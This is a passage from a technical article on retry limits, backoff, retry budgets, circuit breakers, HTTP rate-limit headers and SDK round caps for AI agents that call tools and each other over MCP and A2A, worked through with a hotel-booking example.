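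*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced a framework for failures of this kind. A trigger (here, the stalled database) overloads the system, and a sustaining effect (the retries) keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. At 30 calls a second, the room search would be in the framework's stable state, because three attempts at each call would make only 90 calls a second and the tool would catch up. At 60 it is vulnerable, though it may run for months without trouble. If callers at three hops all retry, each search could take 27 attempts, and the tool would be stable only below about 3.7 searches a second.

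The tool could recover by skipping calls whose deadline has passed. Otherwise, operators usually have to cut the load well below its normal level. Google describes a service that runs well at 10,000 requests a second but starts to crash at 11,000. Reducing the load to 9,000 would almost certainly not stop the crashes, because few servers would still be healthy. If only a tenth were healthy, the load would have to fall to about 1,000.

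Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for metastable failures (*Metastable Failures in the Wild*, 2022). They found 21 at companies of various sizes and added one from Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of the 21 (11 in the paper's text, 12 in its table). One of these, at IBM, lasted more than three days.

This is good evidence that retries can prolong a serious outage, but it doesn't show what share of all outages they prolong. Huang and colleagues looked only at incidents severe enough for a public report, and extra load from retries was one of the signs they searched for. The dated incidents run from 2011 to 2021, so they can't show how often AI agents cause the same problem. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), written by employees of a large cloud company, describes metastable failures as rare.

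Failures that retries make worse are easy to overlook because they are rare. Brooker (2021) points out that adding retries lowers the everyday error rate, so a team that watches only that rate will think it has improved the system while making it more vulnerable.

### Waiting before a retry

Backoff means waiting longer after each failed attempt. The wait should also be partly random. Otherwise, a thousand agents that lost the same tool at the same moment would all return to it together. One common version works like this:

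```
after failed attempt n (n = 0, 1, 2, ...):
    limit = min(cap, base × 2ⁿ)
    wait a random time between 0 and limit
    try again, unless the attempts or the deadline have run out
```

With a base of one second and a cap of 30 seconds, the first wait is at most one second, the next at most two and the third at most four. According to *Resilience Patterns*, a design handbook, this version cut clients' total work by more than half in Brooker's simulations, compared with using no randomness.

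gRPC's *Retry* describes a narrower range. The library varies each delay by up to 20% either way, so a first delay of 100 milliseconds becomes 80 to 120.

Backoff spreads retries out, but doesn't reduce their number if the fault lasts longer than the waits. gRPC's example policy allows four attempts, with delays of about 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 seconds between them. If each attempt fails immediately, the caller uses all four in less than a second, so during a one-minute outage a call can still produce all four attempts.

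### Retrying at one layer

Google advises developers to decide whether a given layer needs to retry at all. For the booking, the companies could agree on this rule:

1. The agent that called the failing tool makes up to three attempts.
2. If they all fail, it returns an error that tells its caller not to retry.
3. Every agent above passes on that error, or continues without the missing result.

The room search then receives 3 calls instead of 27, and the whole booking takes 12 calls instead of the usual 10. If only the assistant retried, the room search would also receive 3 calls, but the assistant would repeat the entire tree of calls each time, for a total of 30. Retrying at the lowest layer therefore usually takes the fewest calls.

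The rule depends on recognizing the error in step 2, which is hard in MCP. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server reports failures of an underlying service and mistakes in the caller's input in the same way, as a result with `isError` set to true and a text explanation. A program can't reliably tell whether the tool is overloaded or a date was in the wrong format. Companies that want to retry at only one layer need to agree on a machine-readable reason for the error, as they would for a breach of the depth limit.

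### Retry budgets

A retry budget caps retries as a share of a caller's ordinary requests, so it still works when several layers retry. With a budget of 10%, the caller follows these steps:

1. Each ordinary request adds a tenth of a credit.
2. Each retry costs one credit.
3. If the caller has less than one credit, it returns the error instead of retrying. It still sends first attempts.
4. Credits expire after a few seconds, so the caller can't save them up for the next outage.

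Suppose each agent has a retry budget of 10%, travellers request 100 bookings, and the room search fails every time. The assistant may send 110 calls to the booking agent. The booking agent can't distinguish retries from new requests, so it may send 121 calls to the hotel agent, which may send about 133 to the room search. The load rises by a factor of 1.1³, or about 1.33. A 20% budget would raise it by a factor of 1.2³, or about 1.73, while three attempts at each hop without a budget would raise it by a factor of 27.

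Finagle, Twitter's library for calls between services, includes a retry budget by default. *Retry Budgets* (Oliver, 2016) gives its size as 20% of requests plus a minimum of 10 retries a second. Linkerd and Envoy, two programs that carry traffic between a company's services, also limit retries. Linkerd's *Configuring Retries* documents the same default budget as Finagle, while Linkerd's *Retries* covers a newer method that counts retries for each request. Envoy's *Circuit breakers (proto)* lists a fixed cap as the default and a budget as an option.

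| Software | Default | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Finagle | 20% of requests, plus 10 retries a second | Credits expire after 10 seconds |
| Linkerd, budget | 20% of requests, plus 10 retries a second | Counts requests over 10 seconds |
| Linkerd, newer method | One retry per request | Applies once a developer has chosen which errors to retry |
| Envoy | Three retries at once to each group of servers | The optional budget is 20% of active and waiting requests, but never less than three at once |
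| gRPC | No retry policy | Without one, retries only when it is certain that no server has processed the call |

The minimum of 10 retries a second makes sense for a web service with thousands of requests a second, but it can make the budget ineffective for an agent with little traffic. If the hotel agent makes two searches a second, the 20% limit would allow 0.4 retries a second, but the minimum allows 10. The room search could then receive 12 calls a second, six times the usual load. Google's example budget of 60 retries a minute for each process would hold the average to three calls a second. An agent whose calls each require a model run may need an even lower minimum.

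A budget also doesn't limit how often a caller retries a single request. Gateway API's *GEP-3388*, which proposes a common way to configure these budgets, notes that Linkerd's version can retry a request indefinitely as long as the overall share of retries stays within the budget. Callers should therefore also set a maximum number of attempts. The proposal reports that budgets have become less common in Linkerd since it added the newer method, partly because developers can set that method for individual routes.

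### Circuit breakers

A retry budget leaves first attempts alone, so a failing tool still receives all of its ordinary traffic. A circuit breaker stops those calls too. It is a piece of code in the caller with three states:

- **Closed:** Calls go through, and the breaker counts failures. After a set number, for example five in a row, it opens.
- **Open:** The caller gets an error immediately, and nothing reaches the tool. After a set time, for example 30 seconds, the breaker becomes half-open.
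- **Half-open:** The breaker lets one trial call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again for another 30 seconds.

While its breaker is open, the hotel agent can use its saved list of rooms, as it would when it reaches a depth limit. If the company runs hundreds of copies of the agent, each copy should vary its waiting time slightly, or all the trial calls will arrive at once.

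Envoy uses the term "circuit breaking" for caps on parallel work, such as 1,024 requests at once. Setting these caps doesn't create a breaker with the three states above.

The breaker should count only failures that suggest the tool isn't working properly. If five travellers in a row enter a date in the past, the tool should reject their requests, and an open breaker would needlessly block everyone else. MongoDB's *Adaptive token bucket retry policy*, a plan for the database's client libraries, treats a duplicate-key error as a success for this purpose, because the server handled the request correctly.

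### Retry throttling in gRPC

gRPC can pause retries according to how many recent calls have failed. gRPC's *Request Hedging* sets out the steps, with example values of 10 for `maxTokens` and 0.1 for `tokenRatio`. These tokens are only a score and have nothing to do with the text that a model processes.

1. For each server, the client starts with a score of 10.
2. Every failed call subtracts 1.
3. Every successful call adds 0.1.
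4. The client may retry only while the score is above half the maximum, which is 5.

Five failures in a row bring the score to 5, and retries stop. Ordinary calls continue, and their results show whether the server has recovered. With these values, ten successes make up for one failure, so the score falls whenever more than one call in eleven fails. If a long outage brings the score to zero, retries resume only after 51 successful calls.

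The server can also control retries by adding a field called `grpc-retry-pushback-ms` to its response, with the number of milliseconds to wait. If the room search sets this field to 5000, the client waits five seconds before its next attempt. If it sets a negative number, the client doesn't retry. HTTP's `Retry-After` header serves a similar purpose.

gRPC's documentation explains both mechanisms for hedging, a method in which the client sends copies of a request to several servers before the first has failed and uses the fastest answer. Hedging can shorten delays for a quick lookup, but it's a poor choice for agents, since every copy may cost a model run.

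A2A can run over gRPC, so its developers could turn on this throttling with a few lines of configuration. But it would miss many failures, because gRPC records a successful call when a remote agent accepts a task, even if the task fails a minute later. MCP has the same problem with proxies, because a tool's error arrives inside an ordinary result. Linkerd decides what to retry from HTTP and gRPC status codes, so it would treat that result as a success. The code that counts failures therefore has to read the protocol's own results, and is better placed in the host or the agent than in a general-purpose proxy.

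### When the model tries again

In ordinary software, a retry repeats the same request, and the library that sends it can identify it as a retry. A language model can also respond to an error by calling the tool again with different arguments.

Under MCP, clients SHOULD pass tool execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself. In one of the specification's examples, a server rejects a departure date because it is not in the future, and includes the current date in the error. The model can then choose a valid date, and its second call is likely to succeed.

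The same behaviour is harmful if the tool is overloaded. Suppose the model searches for "hotels near the conference centre", gets an error, and then searches for "rooms within 2 km of the conference centre". The new call has a new identifier and new arguments, so the library treats it as an ordinary request and adds credit to the retry budget instead of deducting it.

The model's attempts also multiply the library's. If the library tries each call three times and the model tries three wordings, each agent makes nine attempts. Over three hops, the room search could receive 9³ = 729 calls for one booking.

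The host can prevent this as follows:

1. It records each failed call under the user's task and the name of the tool.
2. After a timeout or a sign of overload, it counts every further call to that tool for the same task as a retry, whatever the arguments.
3. After an error in the input, it allows a few corrected calls under a separate cap.
4. When either allowance runs out, it removes the tool from the model's list for the rest of the task and tells the model why.

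Step 2 will sometimes count a new request, such as a search in a second city, as a retry. This does little harm, because the tool is probably still overloaded. The host shouldn't count calls that it repeats with a user's answers, since the round cap already covers those.

### Calls that are not safe to repeat

If a reply is lost, the caller can't tell whether the tool did the work. Repeating a room search does no harm, but if the hotel agent repeats a reservation, the traveller may pay for two rooms. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

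The current revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has made repeated requests more likely. Earlier revisions let a client reconnect after a broken connection and receive the messages it had missed. The current revision removes this feature, so a broken response stream loses the request, and the client MUST send it again as a new request with a new identifier. The server can't use that identifier to recognize the repeat. The rule sets no maximum number of repeats, so a client needs its own limit.

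MCP lets a server mark a tool as safe to repeat with the `idempotentHint` annotation. *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (olaservo, 2026), merged in May 2026, added this and three similar hints to all 18 tools in an official example server. Only one tool had annotations before that, so developers who copied the example had little reason to include them.

The hint is useful for deciding when to retry automatically, but it doesn't make a tool idempotent. Clients MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The hint covers only repeated calls with the same arguments, so it doesn't apply to a call that the model has reworded. TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* reports that the US National Security Agency noted in its May 2026 guidance that MCP doesn't directly enforce idempotency.

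A server can provide real protection with an idempotency key, a value that identifies one intended action:

1. Before the first attempt, the host creates a key for the action, such as `trip-81/hotel`.
2. Every repeat carries the same key, even if the model has changed the wording.
3. The server looks up the key before it does anything. If the key is new, the server saves it and makes the reservation. If the key belongs to a finished reservation, the server returns the stored result.
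4. If a first attempt is still running, the server reports this instead of starting a second one.
5. If the key is known but the arguments have changed, for example from a twin room to a double, the server returns an error. The host can then check whether the first reservation went through.

The server has to save the key in a database that all its copies share, because a repeated MCP request can reach any of them. It also has to keep the key for longer than any caller might go on retrying.

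Neither protocol defines a standard field for such a key, but MCP servers can get a similar effect with handles. For example, one tool places a room on hold and returns a handle, and a second tool takes that handle and confirms the hold. If the host repeats the confirmation, the server returns the reservation already made for that hold. Repeating the first call creates an extra hold, which expires at no charge to the traveller.

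A2A's message identifiers can also reveal a repeated message, but only if the client's library keeps the same identifier when it resends it.

Such an identifier protects only one hop. If the booking agent misses a duplicate, it will send the hotel agent a new message with a new identifier, and the hotel agent will treat it as a new request. Agents can avoid this by building each identifier from the one they received. If the assistant sends `trip-81`, the booking agent sends `trip-81/hotel` to the hotel agent, and the hotel agent sends `trip-81/hotel/room` to the reservation tool. A repeat that starts at the assistant then reaches the tool with the same identifier as the original, so the tool books only one room.

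## Telling callers how fast they may call

A caller with access to its limit can slow down before reaching it, so it has fewer failed calls to retry. Over HTTP, a server can refuse a call with a status code, signal the caller to wait, or report how much of the caller's quota is left.

### Status 429 and Retry-After

HTTP status 429, "Too Many Requests", means that a client has sent too many requests in a given time. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defines the code but lets the server decide how to count requests. A server may count requests to one resource, to the whole server or to a group of servers, and it may identify the user by a credential or a cookie. Servers don't have to send 429. During an attack it may be better to drop the connection, because sending even a refusal uses resources.

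Some servers reject calls over the rate limit with a code other than 429. By default, the web server nginx sends 503, "Service Unavailable", according to http.dev's *429 Too Many Requests*. A client that checks only for 429 would treat nginx's rate limit as an outage.

The `Retry-After` header gives how long a caller should wait before retrying, either as a number of seconds or as a date. Servers send it with 429 and 503 responses and sometimes with redirects, according to http.dev's *Retry-After*. API Evangelist, a site that catalogues APIs, recommends seconds because the server's and caller's clocks can disagree. It also advises sending the real waiting time rather than a fixed value such as 60.

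### Reporting the quota that is left

Servers usually send `Retry-After` only once they are refusing calls. Polli, Martínez Ruiz and Miller (2026), in *RateLimit header fields for HTTP*, propose two headers that can also accompany successful responses:

```
RateLimit-Policy: "burst";q=100;w=60, "daily";q=1000;w=86400
RateLimit: "burst";r=50;t=30
```

`RateLimit-Policy` lists the server's limits, each with a quota (`q`) and a window in seconds (`w`). This caller may make 100 requests a minute and 1,000 a day. `RateLimit` shows that the caller has 50 requests left (`r`), which have to last for 30 seconds (`t`).

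Many services already send their own headers, often with names beginning with `X-RateLimit`. Some give the reset time in seconds and others give it as a timestamp, so a client needs separate code for each format.

The proposal is still a draft of the IETF's HTTPAPI working group. Version 11, the latest, is dated 23 May 2026 and expires on 24 November unless another version replaces it. In January, Pardue reviewed version 10 in *draft-ietf-httpapi-ratelimit-headers-10 early Httpdir review*, calling the design sound but rating the document "Not Ready". The largest concern was how vendors may add parameters. Version 11 still lets clients treat extra parameters as comments, so a vendor that added a price per call couldn't expect other companies' clients to act on it.

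### Spacing the calls

Suppose the hotel agent searches for rooms on behalf of many travellers, and the room search allows it 60 calls a minute. One exchange might look like this, with the other headers and the bodies left out:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: room_search

HTTP/1.1 200 OK
RateLimit-Policy: "search";q=60;w=60
RateLimit: "search";r=10;t=30
```

The agent has ten searches for the next 30 seconds. If it sends them all at once, the next traveller may have to wait almost half a minute. If it divides 30 by 10, it can send one every three seconds. It repeats the division after every response:

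| Time | Response | Next call |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | `r=10;t=30` | After 3 seconds |
| 3 s | `r=9;t=27` | After 3 seconds |
| 6 s | `r=4;t=24`, because the server is overloaded and has cut the quota | After 6 seconds |
| 12 s | Status 429, `r=0;t=18`, `Retry-After: 20` | After 20 seconds |

In the last row, the client must follow `Retry-After` rather than `t`. Polli and colleagues recommend that `Retry-After` not end before `t`, but one of their examples has a `Retry-After` of 20 seconds, a `t` of 40 seconds and 15 remaining calls. A client that received this response could wait 20 seconds and then spread the 15 calls over the next 20.

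The numbers are only hints. A server may refuse a call when `r` is positive or answer one when `r` is zero, and the quota may not be full again when `t` runs out. Dividing `r` by `t` can also give a dangerously high rate. Polli and colleagues describe a service that allows 10,000 requests in 1,000 seconds, an average of ten a second. If it reports `r=10000;t=10`, a client that divides the two will send 1,000 a second. Clients therefore need their own maximum rate.

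The calculation also holds only if nobody else is using the quota. If the hotel company runs five copies of its agent with one credential, each copy may receive `r=10` and schedule ten calls, for a total of 50. The copies need either a shared counter or a fixed portion of the quota each.

### What to count

The draft defines three units: requests, bytes of content and concurrent requests. It has no unit for model tokens or computing time, although other specifications could register one.

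The number of requests is a poor measure of an agent's work, because one A2A message can start an hour of model runs while a status check takes almost no computation. The draft lets each server decide which requests use up quota, so the hotel agent could count new tasks against the quota and exempt status checks or give them a looser limit.

For long tasks, a cap on calls in progress tracks load more closely than a rate limit does. KubeMQ, a messaging software vendor, caps concurrent calls to each agent behind its A2A gateway at 100 by default, according to its *Concurrency & Limits*.

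### Whom to charge

The operator of the room search also has to decide whose quota a call uses:

| Charge | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller | One runaway trip can't use up everyone's quota | The hotel agent has to identify the traveller, and could invent new ones |
| The agent | Its credential already identifies it | All its travellers share one quota, and its company can get more quota by adding agents |
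| The host that took the traveller's request | The limit covers a faulty assistant that acts through several agents | The room search has no direct contact with that host |
| The organisation | The quota matches the contract and the bill | One faulty agent can block the company's other agents |

A limit on each company and a limit on each trip work better together than either does alone. Suppose the hotel company may make 600 searches a minute, and one trip gets into a loop that makes 20 a second. The loop uses up the quota in 30 seconds and locks out every other traveller for the rest of the minute. If the operator also limits each trip to 30 searches a minute, the loop can use at most 5% of the company's quota. The company's limit still applies if the hotel agent, which supplies the trip's identifier, gets it wrong.

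The optional parameter `pk`, or partition key, identifies which quota a response describes. An agent that acts for many travellers needs this information. Polli and colleagues recommend that servers build the key only from information in the request and exclude sensitive information, so a traveller's email address should not be used.

MCP clients should also give their name in every request. A server shouldn't track quotas by that name alone, because a client could get a new quota by changing its name.

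### Choosing the window and staggering the returns

Many services need a limit over a short window to protect the server from sudden load, and another over a long window to cap total use. A caller limited only to 1,000 requests a day could send them all in one minute, and one limited only to 100 a minute could send 144,000 in a day.

A long window can also leave a caller with few requests for hours. In one of the draft's examples, a client has used 4,900 of its 5,000 daily requests after 14 hours. The server reports `r=100;t=36000`, meaning that 100 requests remain for the next 36,000 seconds, or one every six minutes. A traveller won't wait that long for a room search, so the hotel agent might save the remaining requests for reservations and search elsewhere.

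If everyone's daily quota resets at 18:00, many callers will probably return at that moment. The server can prevent this by giving callers slightly different times. Suppose it refuses 3,000 callers at once and can handle 100 calls a second. If it sends them all `Retry-After: 60`, they return together, but if it sends random values between 60 and 120 seconds, about 50 return each second. Clients can also add a random delay, but they shouldn't shorten the one they received.

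Some clients limit how long they wait. ECMWF's *aviso 2.0.0*, client software from a European weather-forecasting centre, caps the wait at five minutes because a misconfigured or hostile server could specify a wait of hours. The cap keeps a program from getting stuck, but it works poorly with daily quotas. A client that retried every five minutes for ten hours would make 120 useless calls. An agent should stop using the tool and report when it expects the tool to be available.

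### Limiting one tool at a gateway

A single limit for a whole MCP server treats a cheap search like a reservation. The `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers let a gateway set a separate limit for each operation without reading the body:

```
Mcp-Method    Mcp-Name        calls a minute for each caller
tools/list    (none)          5
tools/call    room_search     120
tools/call    reserve_room    10
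```

A caller might label a reservation as a search to get the higher limit. The gateway would let it through, but the server would reject it because the label doesn't match the request. The operator should also set the reservation limit high enough to allow for questions to the user, since each round of questions adds a request. A reservation that takes two rounds uses three of the ten calls.

The current revision of Model Context Protocol also lets a tool's developer mark a parameter to be copied into a header. If the room search's developer marked the trip's identifier, the gateway could apply the limit of 30 searches per trip.

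MCP has a separate signal for lists. A server's answer to `tools/list` must include `ttlMs`, a hint about how many milliseconds the list will stay fresh. If the value is 3,600,000, a client has no reason to ask again for an hour. Ordinary tool results don't have to include this field.

In A2A's REST version, a gateway that reads only addresses and headers can set separate limits for sending messages and checking tasks, because they use different addresses. It can't do this in the JSON-RPC version, which puts the operation's name in the body. In either version, the gateway can't tell a search from a reservation if both use the "send message" operation.

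### Rate-limit errors in MCP and A2A

The A2A Protocol defines nine errors of its own, none of which covers rate limits. It lists "rate limit exceeded" and a failed database connection as examples of system errors. For these it suggests HTTP 500 or 503 and JSON-RPC -32603, "Internal error", and the server may add a `Retry-After` header. A client that receives only the suggested code can't tell whether it called too often or the agent failed.

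The 2026-07-28 revision of MCP adds error codes for mismatched headers, missing client capabilities and unsupported versions, but none for rate limits, so vendors have to choose their own code, as they do for depth limits.

Services already report errors in different ways. AWS's *A2A protocol contract*, which covers agents on Amazon's AgentCore platform, pairs HTTP 429 with its own code, -32053, in the response body. KubeMQ's *Error Handling* describes a gateway that returns errors with HTTP 200, the status for success, and puts the error in the body. Clients have to read both the status and the body, because a client that checked only the status would miss KubeMQ's error and AWS's code.

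A single error code can also cover two different problems. AWS uses -32053 both for throttling and for an exhausted service quota. Google's *Error handling, rate limiting, and quota management*, which covers an API with an MCP connection, lists 429 for exceeding either a rate limit or a project's quota, and recommends retries with increasing delays in both cases. These retries work when a limit lasts a few seconds, but not when a quota stays exhausted for hours.

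Polli and colleagues offer a more precise format. The body of a refusal can name the policy the client exceeded, such as "daily", and give one of three machine-readable reasons: an exceeded quota, a temporary loss of capacity, or abnormal usage. An agent that received "abnormal usage" could check itself for a loop instead of just waiting.

### How a refusal reaches the host or the model

If a gateway refuses an MCP call with HTTP status 429, the host's client library receives that status instead of a tool result. The model receives only what the host passes on. The host can often wait and repeat the call without involving the model, which saves a model run.

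If the service behind a tool returns a 429, the MCP server may turn it into an ordinary tool error, and the model may respond by rewording the search instead of waiting. The server should therefore return the reason for the error and the length of the wait in a form the host's code can read.

Client libraries can lose this information too. In June 2026, kabir (2026), a collaborator on A2A's Java library, proposed including the response headers in the library's errors so that calling code could read `Retry-After`. Developers should check whether their version includes these headers before relying on them.

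MCP also works over a local connection, called stdio, in which the host and server exchange messages through a program's standard input and output. There is no HTTP status or header, so the server has to put the signal in the message itself. For example:

```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7,
 "error": {"code": -32015, "message": "Rate limit exceeded",
           "data": {"reason": "rate_limited", "retryAfterSeconds": 40}}}
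```

The code and the two fields under `data` are invented for this example, so the host's developer would have to know about them. Local servers can also miscount. If three applications on one computer each start their own copy of a server with the same API key, each copy counts only its own calls, and together they may exceed the key's quota.

### How the reason gets lost

Suppose the room search refuses the hotel agent's call and asks it to wait 40 seconds. In the earlier deadline example, the hotel agent has exactly 40 seconds left at this point, so waiting would leave no time for the search. It reports a failure, and the reason disappears on the way to the traveller:

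```
room search   → hotel agent      status 429, Retry-After: 40
hotel agent   → booking agent    task failed, no rooms found
booking agent → assistant        task completed with flight and car only
assistant     → traveller        no hotels available on these dates
```

The traveller may change the trip dates even though a second attempt a minute later would have found a room. The assistant might also repeat the whole booking immediately, and the room search would refuse it again.

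The other choices hide the reason too. If the hotel agent has more time and waits, its task stays in the "working" state. If it switches to another supplier, the traveller may pay more without learning why. The booking agent can't look up the cause itself, because A2A doesn't expose the hotel agent's tools.

The hotel agent could put a reason and the remaining wait in the task's status message, without naming its supplier. Each agent above it would subtract the elapsed time and pass on the rest. The assistant could then offer to try again in half a minute.

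The hotel agent shouldn't just forward the 429, because that would mean the booking agent itself had made too many calls. If the hotel agent has to turn away new tasks until its supplier recovers, a 503 with `Retry-After` is more accurate.

Polli and colleagues say that a gateway that isn't part of the service shouldn't remove the RateLimit fields or make the quota look more generous. This rule covers programs that forward a response, so it doesn't apply to the hotel agent, which writes a new one.

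### Whether clients obey

In API Evangelist's catalogue, 229 API providers declare `Retry-After` in their published specifications. This is evidence that the header is in use, but it doesn't show how many clients wait. At least one client, ECMWF's, reads the header, but it may still call again too early. Neither source measures the behaviour of AI agents.

The operator of the room search could use its own logs to measure how often callers wait as long as `Retry-After` specifies. For every 429 with that header, it would check whether the same credential called again before the wait was over. It should count calls with new arguments too, since a model may have reworded the search. A high share of early calls could mean that an agent ignores the header, or that several copies of the agent share a credential and only one of them received the refusal.

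## Choosing default values in SDKs and host applications

An agent gets much of its code, and many of its limits, from libraries. The MCP project maintains libraries for building clients and servers, called software development kits (SDKs), in several programming languages. If neither the specification nor the developer sets a value, the SDK's default becomes the limit.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification sets no maximum number of rounds of questions in a multi round-trip request. But servers MUST NOT assume that a client will answer the questions or repeat the call, so a client can stop after any round and still conform.

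The Python, TypeScript and Ruby clients stop after 10 rounds by default. A call that reaches this cap takes 11 requests, the original and ten repeats. In the booking example, the supplier agents make six tool calls in total, so one trip could cause up to 60 rounds and 66 requests. No company chose 60 rounds as a limit, and none would see that total in its logs, because each supplier counts only the rounds for its own two tools, which is at most 20.

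According to Model Context Protocol's *What's new in v2*, a plain installation of the Python library now gives version 2, which supports the 2026-07-28 revision. New Python projects on that revision therefore get the cap by default.

### Where the numbers came from

The Ruby client's default limit is 10, which Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results* describes as "matching the TypeScript and Python SDKs". None of the SDK guides gives a measurement or any other reason for the original choice of 10.

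A second default, 8, comes from the compatibility layers in some servers. A client on an older revision can't repeat a call with answers attached, so the layer sends it each question as a separate request, collects the answers and runs the tool's code again. Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, the TypeScript guide, explains that 8 is deliberately lower than the client's 10 because the layer keeps the client's original request open for the whole exchange. Model Context Protocol's *InputRequiredShim*, which documents the PHP version, gives the same reason. This explains why the layer's limit should be lower than the client's, but not why the values are 8 and 10.

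| Library | Client's cap on the 2026-07-28 revision | Server's cap for older clients |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 10 | 8 |
| Python | 10 | No layer for questions that a developer returns by hand, so the call fails at once |
| Ruby | 10 | 8 |
| PHP | Higher than 8 | 8 |
| C# | None given in its guide | 10 |
| FastMCP for TypeScript | 10, from the TypeScript SDK | 8 |

FastMCP for TypeScript, a framework from Prefect, passes a developer's round settings straight to the SDK's client, so an application built on it uses the SDK's default limit of 10 rounds unless someone changes it. The Go library also delivers sampling requests through these rounds, and its users should check that it has a cap before relying on one.

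A server developer can't set the client's cap and often won't know which library the client uses. A tool that never needs more than eight rounds will work within every numerical default in the table.

### How the protocol version changes the cap

The TypeScript client uses the older revisions unless its developer opts in to the new one. Suppose the hotel agent uses this client with its default settings, and the room search runs on the TypeScript server. The connection then uses an older revision, so the server's cap of 8 applies. If the hotel company turns on version negotiation, the client's cap of 10 applies instead, even though nobody has changed either limit.

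The C# client prefers the new revision. Model Context Protocol's C# guide, *Multi Round-Trip Requests (MRTR)*, describes the SDK's compatibility layer as "intentionally limited to 10 retry rounds" and advises developers to require the new revision for tools that need more. This works only if the client also allows more than 10 rounds. A tool that asks twelve questions one at a time would still fail with the Python, TypeScript or Ruby client's default settings.

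A better solution is to ask for several things at once, because one result can contain any number of questions. The hotel's tool could ask for the dates, the room type and the guest's name in a single round.

This also means a round cap doesn't limit the number of questions. A result can contain sampling requests too, which are requests for the host to run its model. A server that put 50 of them into every result could cause 500 model runs in ten rounds. A host that wants to limit its costs therefore needs a separate cap on sampling requests, or has to decline them all.

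### What happens in each round

Each round runs the tool's code from the beginning. Suppose the reservation tool fetches the current price from a separate rates service before it requests the traveller's confirmation. If the exchange reaches ten rounds, the tool's code runs 11 times, calling the rates service each time. If the rates service is itself an MCP tool and uses all ten of its rounds each time, those 11 calls produce 121 requests.

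The tool can avoid most of this by asking its questions before it does any work. It can also store earlier results in `requestState`, a string that the client returns with each repeated request. The TypeScript guide recommends keeping earlier answers there too, because each repeated request carries only the latest round's answers.

With a cap of eight rounds and one question per round, a request could stay open for 80 minutes, because the TypeScript and PHP layers wait up to ten minutes for each answer. Both guides explain that people need longer to answer than the usual timeout allows. The TypeScript guide gives this "protocol default" as 60 seconds, while the PHP documentation gives the protocol's default as 120 seconds. At most one of these can be a rule of the protocol, so developers should check whether a "protocol default" comes from the specification or only from a library.

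Rounds without questions have the opposite problem, because they use up the cap too quickly. The C# guide suggests them as a way for a busy server to postpone work. The Python client waits 50 milliseconds before the first such repeat, then doubles the wait each time, up to 250 milliseconds. If an overloaded C# server postponed a job this way, a Python client could use all ten rounds and give up after 2.1 seconds of waiting, plus the time the requests took.

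Ten rounds may be plenty for questions to a person, but two seconds is a short time for a server to recover. A client should count rounds that ask a person questions separately from rounds that wait for a server. It could limit questions by number and waiting by time, with much longer pauses between attempts.

In an example from Prefect's guide, a tool adds a long list of numbers a few at a time and keeps its position in `requestState`. If the configuration has no signing key, the tool can't read its position back, so it starts again on every round until none are left. On a connection to an older client, the call fails after about two seconds with the message "still required input after 8 rounds". The cap ends the loop, but a developer who reads that message may look for a missing answer instead of the missing key.

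### The error at the limit

When a client built with *mcp*, Model Context Protocol's Python package, exceeds its cap on rounds, it raises an error in the host's code. The error message gives the number of rounds and suggests either raising the cap or running the loop manually.

Naming the setting in the error is useful because the developer can find it immediately. But both remedies weaken the limit, and neither helps if the server keeps changing its question. The error should first suggest checking whether the last few questions were nearly the same, which would point to a loop. It should also include the tool's name and the last question.

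For a tool call, the TypeScript compatibility layer instead reports this failure as an ordinary tool result marked as an error, which a host will probably pass to its model. The model may then call the tool again, which starts a new count, so three calls would allow 24 rounds under a cap of 8. A host that already counts retries for each user task can prevent this by counting rounds for each task too.

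### Defaults in a host application

Hermes Agent is an agent program that can call other agents over A2A and accept tasks from them. Nous Research's *A2A (Agent-to-Agent)* lists the following defaults:

| Setting | Default | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Request rate | 60 a minute | Requests from one caller |
| Turns | 5, with a maximum of 20 | Exchanges in one A2A context, to stop two agents from answering each other forever |
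| Reply time | 300 seconds | How long Hermes waits for its own agent to answer |
| Calls to other A2A agents | Off | Whether Hermes can pass work on over A2A |

The rate limit alone wouldn't stop the first section's two-agent loop, which makes 30 calls a minute. The turn cap would stop it in well under a minute if both agents stayed in the same context. The turn cap wouldn't reliably stop the three-agent cycle, because the package agent starts a new task, and possibly a new context, on each pass.

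The last default is the most effective against that cycle. An operator has to enable outgoing A2A calls separately for each place where Hermes receives requests, including incoming A2A tasks. Until then, a task that arrives over A2A can't continue to another agent over A2A, so the cycle ends at Hermes without needing a hop count, but Hermes also can't act as a booking agent that delegates to suppliers. Once the operator enables these calls, Hermes can send a task to every known agent with a given skill, and the documented settings include no limit on the number of agents.

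The maximum of 20 turns is also a good idea. An operator who finds five turns too few can raise the setting, but not so far that the protection disappears. The MCP guides do not mention a ceiling for their round caps.

A limit of five turns in Hermes isn't directly comparable to a limit of five levels of sub-agents in OpenClaw or ten rounds in an MCP client. A company that combines these programs has to write down what each setting counts before it can work out how large a call tree may become.

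### Choosing a value from ordinary runs

A company with its own traffic can do better than copy a default:

1. Run with a generous cap and record how many rounds each call needs.
2. Inspect the calls that reached the cap. Separate the loops from calls that were making progress.
3. Choose a percentile of the ordinary calls, and set the cap above it.
4. Return an error that gives the limit, the count and the last question.
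5. Record how often calls reach the new cap, and repeat the exercise when the tools change.

Suppose the hotel company records 10,000 calls to its reservation tool with a cap of 10. These numbers are invented:

| Rounds needed | Calls |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8,200 |
| 1 | 1,310 |
| 2 | 340 |
| 3 | 100 |
| 4 | 30 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 1 |
| Stopped at 10 | 3 |

The company inspects the last three and finds the same question repeated with a slightly different price. It excludes them from the measurement because counting loops would raise the limit meant to stop them.

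It also leaves out the 8,200 calls with no questions. They are little help in judging how many questions a reservation needs, and including them would make a low cap look safer than it is. The 99.9th percentile is five rounds among all the ordinary calls, but six among the 1,797 with at least one question.

The company can now compare several caps:

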